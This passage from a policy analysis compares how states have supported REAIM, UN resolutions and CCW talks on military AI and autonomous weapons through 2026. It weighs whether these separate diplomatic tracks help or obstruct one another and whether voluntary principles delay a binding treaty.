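For India and Israel, the table covers only the most recent REAIM document. Most "for" entries on autonomous weapons are inferred, because the published accounts list the states that voted against or abstained and give little information about the rest. Sixteen UN members did not take part in the 2025 Assembly vote. The entries in the military AI column are not inferred in this way. All eight states are parties to the CCW, and three (the United States, the Netherlands and Britain) belong to NATO.

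The United States changed its position the most. In 2023 it launched the Political Declaration, endorsed the Call to Action and voted in committee for the first resolution on autonomous weapons. In 2024 it endorsed the Blueprint and voted for the first resolution on military AI. After the administration changed in January 2025, the United States voted against all three AI texts in the General Assembly that December. It did not endorse the Pathways to Action in February 2026, and by July 2026 it had suspended work on its own Declaration.

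China endorsed the REAIM Call to Action in 2023 but neither of the later REAIM documents. At the UN, it has backed general discussion of military AI while avoiding a position on autonomous weapons. It voted for the military AI text in the 2025 committee, including four paragraphs that the United States opposed, and was not among the states that voted against the text or abstained in the Assembly. It abstained on the Austrian-led autonomous weapons resolutions in 2023 and 2025.

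India has moved in the opposite direction from the United States, though its shift has drawn less attention. It voted against the autonomous weapons draft in 2023, but by December 2025 it was neither voting against nor abstaining. South Korea, the Netherlands and Britain supported every text in the table, as we would expect of REAIM's two founders and a close ally.

### How far the memberships overlap

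All 45 states on the Spanish list of current REAIM supporters voted for the military AI draft in the First Committee in November 2025, and 41 of them were among its 64 sponsors. The four that did not sponsor it were Ecuador, Ghana, Panama and Senegal.

Another 118 states voted for the UN text but did not endorse the Pathways to Action. They include Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa, so few large countries outside Europe have endorsed the Pathways to Action. Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria also co-sponsored the UN draft. This supports Harjani and Liu's view that the resolutions bring REAIM's ideas to a wider audience, at least if we measure the audience by votes.

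Support overlaps less between the two UN series. Poland and Türkiye co-sponsored the military AI draft but then abstained in the Assembly on autonomous weapons, and China also supported only the military AI text. A government can accept a general text on responsible use and still be wary of one that points towards negotiations on a particular weapon.

### What the totals can and cannot measure

The 163 votes for the 2025 UN resolution and the 45 endorsements of REAIM's Pathways to Action are a poor measure of the texts' relative popularity, because the resolution asked much less of states. It mainly asked them to hold more talks. Pathways to Action invites governments to review weapons, train users and keep audit trails, and a defence ministry may want to check each of these before a minister signs. Some states that voted yes would probably have endorsed the REAIM text if it had asked for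 as little.

Every UN member could vote, but only invited states could endorse the Pathways to Action, and Russia was not invited. About half the countries Spain invited attended. Some small foreign ministries may have stayed away because they lacked money or staff.

Roll-call votes do not always reflect states' positions. Bolivia co-sponsored the 2025 military AI draft but does not appear among the states that voted on it in committee. On an unrelated draft in the same session, Canada later told the UN that it had meant to abstain, and the UN added a note but left the tally unchanged. A shift of two or three votes from one year to the next is therefore weak evidence that states changed their positions.

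The totals also count every state equally. Luxembourg's endorsement adds as much to the Pathways to Action total as China's would have, although China's would affect far more military AI. The loss of the United States' endorsement therefore matters more to REAIM than the fall from about 60 endorsements to 45.

Like the wording of the texts, none of these figures shows whether armed forces comply.

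## How the tracks have helped and obstructed one another

The Netherlands and South Korea, which sponsor both REAIM and the UN resolutions on military AI, are the main link between the tracks. The United States and Russia have done most of the obstructing, though they object to different things. Some states that vote for the UN resolutions also dislike how much the texts draw on REAIM.

### What the tracks have lent one another

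The first REAIM summit, in 2023, gave the United States an audience for its Political Declaration. The arrangement was more a courtesy than a joint project, because the Declaration did not depend on the summit's Call to Action.

REAIM and the UN resolutions are more closely connected. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), a machine transcript of the debate on 6 November 2025, Russia complained that two paragraphs of the military AI draft promoted "non inclusive" formats, above all the REAIM summits. The committee voted on each paragraph separately. Ten states abstained on one and seven on the other, but none voted against either, and Russia had announced that it would abstain. South Korea told the committee that it had convened a Security Council debate on AI that September, in which about 80 member states and observers took part.

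GC REAIM's views reached the UN more slowly. The Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI included a submission from GC REAIM, alongside others from the International Committee of the Red Cross and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. A year later, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) scheduled an overview of that report for the opening session of the Geneva exchanges, according to its *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). GC REAIM's views were therefore in the background papers, but as one submission among dozens, and the report came out three months before GC REAIM published its own recommendations.

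The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, works with both REAIM and the UN. It publicised its regional and industry work at the A Coruña summit and looked for companies to help write a framework of responsible industry behaviour. It then scheduled a conference on AI and security for 18 and 19 June 2026, directly after the UN exchanges, so that people travelling to Geneva could attend both. This kind of coordination takes little effort and requires no government to change its position.

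### Objections from states that voted yes

Harjani and Liu see the UN resolutions as a way to bring REAIM's ideas to more states. Mexico voted for the 2025 draft but objected to this use of the resolutions. It told the committee that UN members had not yet agreed what "responsible use" means, and it suspected the sponsors of deciding the meaning in advance. It disliked a paragraph that, in its view, presented talks among small groups of like-minded countries as inclusive multilateral exchanges. It was also concerned about resistance to clear references to significant human control.

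Egypt is in the core group of states that helps the sponsors prepare the resolution. It also voted yes, but said that a text on military AI should not mention human control "in a thinned out manner" or treat the technology's opportunities as equal to its risks. The Netherlands was more optimistic, stating in *UNGA 1C80* that AI in the right hands can protect civilians and prevent wars.

Other states thought the text went too far. India voted for it but abstained on two paragraphs because it does not accept human rights law as a source of obligations in armed conflict. Iran abstained on the whole draft, calling it premature to say that existing international law fully applies to AI. It also feared that "responsible application" could become a reason to restrict other countries' access to technology.

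The sponsors dealt with these disagreements by asking for little. The Netherlands described a "gradual step by step approach" with no fixed endpoint, and the main addition in 2025 was three days of talks. This limited approach helps explain how Mexico and India could both vote yes. It also postponed the question Mexico had raised, and the 2026 resolution is still organised around the word "responsible".

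### The American, Russian and Chinese positions

The United States rejects a UN role in governing AI. Its delegate told the First Committee in November 2025 that UN decisions on how AI develops would hold back innovation and amount to a "gross violation of national sovereignty". The delegate also warned that the resolution could lead to centralised control over the technology and American forces. The United States rejected the resolution's references to human rights law, but said it welcomed engagement outside the UN with other nations.

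American actions have not matched that offer. The United States has stayed out of the Pathways to Action and suspended work on the Political Declaration, its own forum outside the UN. But Vestner and Cleobury write in Just Security that the United States has become less supportive of REAIM without rejecting it as it rejects UN governance of AI.

The American objection does not extend to all UN work on new technology. At the same November meeting, the United States joined a consensus on a permanent UN mechanism for cyber security, although it complained about references to gender and warned against exorbitant costs. The mechanism will work by consensus, as Cuba's delegate noted, so the United States can block anything it dislikes there, but it has no veto when the General Assembly votes on military AI.

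Russia objects to REAIM partly because it considers the process exclusive. At the Geneva exchanges in June 2026, it called REAIM "destructive" and described it as an attempt by a narrow group of countries to impose ready-made solutions on everyone else. It said it could accept a multilateral dialogue on military AI that was inclusive, worked by consensus and involved all the big powers. It proposed the UN Disarmament Commission, which every UN member can attend, as the forum.

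The complaint is fair about REAIM, whose organisers did leave Russia out. It is much weaker against the Geneva exchanges, which were open to every state and which Russia had voted against. Russia had also opposed the paragraph on involving companies, researchers and civil society, so it seems to use "inclusive" to mean inclusive of governments. The Disarmament Commission was also an awkward choice in 2026, because American opposition had already kept it from meeting formally. Vestner and Cleobury describe the proposal as perhaps "mischievous".

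Russia also objected to the draft's substance, telling the First Committee that it promoted an exclusively Western approach and exaggerated the dangers of AI, which in Russia's view can make weapons more effective and reduce errors. Belarus, which abstained, also wanted to keep the subject in existing bodies, naming the CCW's expert group and the Disarmament Commission, which both work by consensus.

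China voted for the 2025 resolution, attended the exchanges and supported a new UN process. It also used the meeting to accuse the United States, which was absent, of weak oversight of its AI companies. Supporting a UN process commits China to little at this stage, because states have not agreed on any terms that would bind its forces. Vestner and Cleobury expect China to be cautious about anything that would limit its military advantages, despite its public support for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Its abstentions on the Austrian-led resolutions are consistent with that expectation.

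### The Geneva exchanges of June 2026

The General Assembly asked for three days of talks on the Secretary-General's report, existing and new proposals for norms, and next steps. UNODA had to send a factual summary to the First Committee before its autumn session, which tied the meeting to the next resolution.

Participants discussed targeting systems and software that recommends courses of action to commanders. Klare's example of a targeting system is the Maven Smart System, which helped American forces identify targets in Iran during the air strikes of February to April 2026. Many governments and civil society groups said that such tools leave less time for human judgement and raise the risk of escalation and civilian deaths. The United States could have explained how it uses Maven, but it did not attend.

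The proposed responses ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Participants did not agree on any of these proposals, and Russia firmly opposed binding measures, but participants largely agreed that further consultations would be useful. According to Vestner and Cleobury, most states wanted a new UN process, and for many the obvious form was an open-ended working group, a negotiating or discussion body that any UN member may join.

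That is real support for more talks, though agreeing to hold them is easier than agreeing on what they should cover. Several states said a working group would need a careful mandate and specific topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems.

### The choice of forum in late 2026

| Date | Forum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | CCW Group of Governmental Experts | Consensus text on autonomous weapons |
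| 22 October 2026 | UNIDIR | Planned launch of a forum on military AI |
| 30 October 2026 | First Committee | Military AI resolution with a "structured dialogue" |
| 21 November 2026 | CCW parties | Agreement to develop rules on autonomous weapons by 2028 |
| April 2027 | REAIM | Fourth summit, planned for Nairobi |

The order of these meetings created a problem for the sponsors of the UN resolutions. The First Committee met in October, but the CCW parties would not decide the future of their expert group until the Review Conference of 16 to 20 November. Launching a large new process in the committee might draw attention away from the CCW, but waiting would delay work on military AI by a year.

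Under the expert group's Dutch chair, the 128 parties reached consensus overnight in early September on a document that could lead to global rules, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). The Dutch government called it a significant breakthrough. But the parties may have agreed partly by removing what many of them most wanted. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news magazine, reports that wording on human control and protection had dropped out of the UN proposal after three years of discussion.

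In October the Netherlands and South Korea went ahead with their third resolution without waiting for the CCW. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* reports that it provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. The phrase suggests something more regular than the three days in June but less formal than a working group with a mandate to negotiate. This fits the step-by-step approach, and it left room for whatever the CCW parties decided three weeks later.

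UNIDIR's forum is separate and does not depend on a General Assembly vote. In ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, the institute's head, Robin Geiss, said the forum would bring together people from every relevant sector, but he was vague about what it would do. The forum is part of a Centre of Excellence that UNIDIR opened in June. Geiss said all five major nuclear powers, including the United States and Russia, had helped to fund the centre. Those two countries had voted against the resolution that led to the June exchanges, so they seem more willing to pay for UN research than to accept a UN process that might produce rules. The centre's planned guidelines for companies will be voluntary.

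The CCW parties then agreed in November to develop rules on autonomous weapons by 2028. They left open whether the rules would be legally binding, which CNA attributes to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. AFP wrote that countries had opened a path to a pact, while the Associated Press wrote that efforts to set rules had run aground. Both descriptions have some basis, because the expert group has a new task and a target date, but the states most able to ignore a political agreement have kept the option of accepting nothing stronger. Secretary-General António Guterres cannot compel governments to negotiate a legally binding instrument, but on 24 November he called for urgent negotiations on one, as Deeb (2026) reports in *U.N. urges responsible AI use and safeguards against autonomous weapons*.

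REAIM is also continuing. In February Harjani and Liu did not know whether there would be a fourth summit, but in June Kenya used the UN exchanges in Geneva to announce one in Nairobi.

### One working group or several tracks

Vestner and Cleobury argue that the present arrangement is fragmented and risks confusion, scattered effort and lost momentum. They favour one open-ended working group at the UN as the main forum. Their most practical argument is that diplomats are short of time. The UN has recently run working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space, and even large delegations struggle to participate fully in all of them.

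Harjani and Liu, writing for RSIS before the exchanges, reject the idea that the UN resolutions drew support away from REAIM. They point out that the same two countries sponsor both and call the resolutions complementary. Shared sponsorship is good evidence of what the Netherlands and South Korea intended, but little evidence of how other governments reacted. A busy foreign ministry could decide that voting for the UN resolutions was enough and skip the REAIM document.

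The voting record fits Harjani and Liu's view better but does not settle the matter. Every state on the Spanish list of Pathways endorsers had voted for the UN draft three months earlier, so REAIM's remaining supporters evidently saw no conflict. The decline from about 60 endorsements to 45 might reflect fatigue, but could equally reflect the change in US policy, worse relations between the big powers or the document's more detailed demands.

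Some researchers regard the number of tracks as reasonable. Bruun and colleagues describe AI in peace and security as a "multifaceted issue that requires a multifaceted response". *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), presented the A Coruña summit as running alongside a UN process that was more formal and, for states, more inclusive. Sweijs and Romansky of HCSS, who also worked for GC REAIM, raised a concern about norm signalling. That concern applies here because more forums give governments more chances to express support without changing anything.

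Events in autumn 2026 offer limited evidence on whether the tracks harm one another. Vestner and Cleobury had worried about launching a UN process before the CCW decided on its expert group. The First Committee voted for the structured dialogue anyway, and the CCW parties still gave the group a new mandate, though a weak one. The dialogue evidently did not prevent them from agreeing on a mandate, but nobody can say what they would have done had there been no dialogue.

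Several tracks would remain even if the UN set up a single working group. The First Committee has no authority over the CCW, so the talks on autonomous weapons would continue separately, and REAIM's hosts could keep holding summits. Vestner and Cleobury accept this, and say there will never be a perfect way to bring everything into one place. They also accept that the current American administration would almost certainly stay out, but reply that a process is universal if every state can join, whether or not every state does. That definition is sensible for a UN body, but we would learn nothing from it about how the absent armed forces behave.

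They suggest that a consensus rule might make the United States and Russia more willing to take part. The American acceptance of the cyber mechanism and Russia's demand for consensus both support this. But the CCW has the same rule, and its November outcome shows what a group may have to give up to reach consensus. The sponsors would have to give up some of the content to bring in the states with the most reason to weaken it.

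Money is a smaller obstacle than time. UN staff estimated the extra cost of the three-day exchanges at just under $78,000, compared with nearly $1 million in the first year for the permanent cyber mechanism. For a meeting open to all UN members, $78,000 is a small sum, although Russia had argued that the Disarmament Commission could hold the same discussion at no extra cost.

The case for merging tracks is strongest for REAIM and the UN resolutions on military AI, which share a subject and sponsors. REAIM stood out because companies and researchers could take part, but the UN exchanges were also open to them, and UNIDIR now consults defence companies directly. Vestner and Cleobury think REAIM could give governments in the global South better access to the people who build the technology, and a summit in Nairobi is well placed to provide it. Harjani and Liu propose that REAIM stop writing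 outcome documents and work on putting safeguards into practice. Either role would give REAIM a purpose that the UN dialogue does not already serve.

### Whether voluntary rules delay a treaty

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots calls for new international law to ensure human control over force. To supporters of such a law, voluntary principles can look like a way to postpone a treaty, because governments that can cite them may face less pressure to accept binding rules.

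The American statement of November 2025 gives this worry some support. Before declining to back the resolution, the United States called itself the "gold standard" for using AI and noted that its military was the first to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons and to adopt ethical principles for AI. It thus cited its own voluntary rules while rejecting a non-binding resolution. However, these were national policies, and the oldest predate REAIM and the Political Declaration.

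There is little evidence that governments are using REAIM in particular as a substitute for a treaty. If they were, we would expect its supporters to resist the resolutions on autonomous weapons, but none of the 45 states that endorsed the Pathways to Action voted against the 2025 resolution. The United States and Russia, the two countries that CNA names as opponents of a stronger CCW agreement, did not endorse the Pathways to Action. The talks on autonomous weapons were also slow for years before the first REAIM summit, and the consensus rule explains that better than later voluntary principles could. Still, voting for a resolution is much easier than ratifying a treaty, so we do not know how many of the 45 would accept strict binding limits.

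Defenders of voluntary principles can also reply that the principles cover uses of AI that a weapons treaty would miss. For example, a treaty on autonomous weapons probably wouldn't cover Maven if an officer approves each target, but the REAIM documents and the Political Declaration do.

This reply shows that a treaty on autonomous weapons would be too narrow to govern all military AI, but not that the rules for everything else must be voluntary. The ban on AI in targeting that participants discussed in Geneva would have been binding. For now, Russian opposition and American absence make voluntary measures much easier to obtain, but states can easily abandon them, as the United States did with the Political Declaration.
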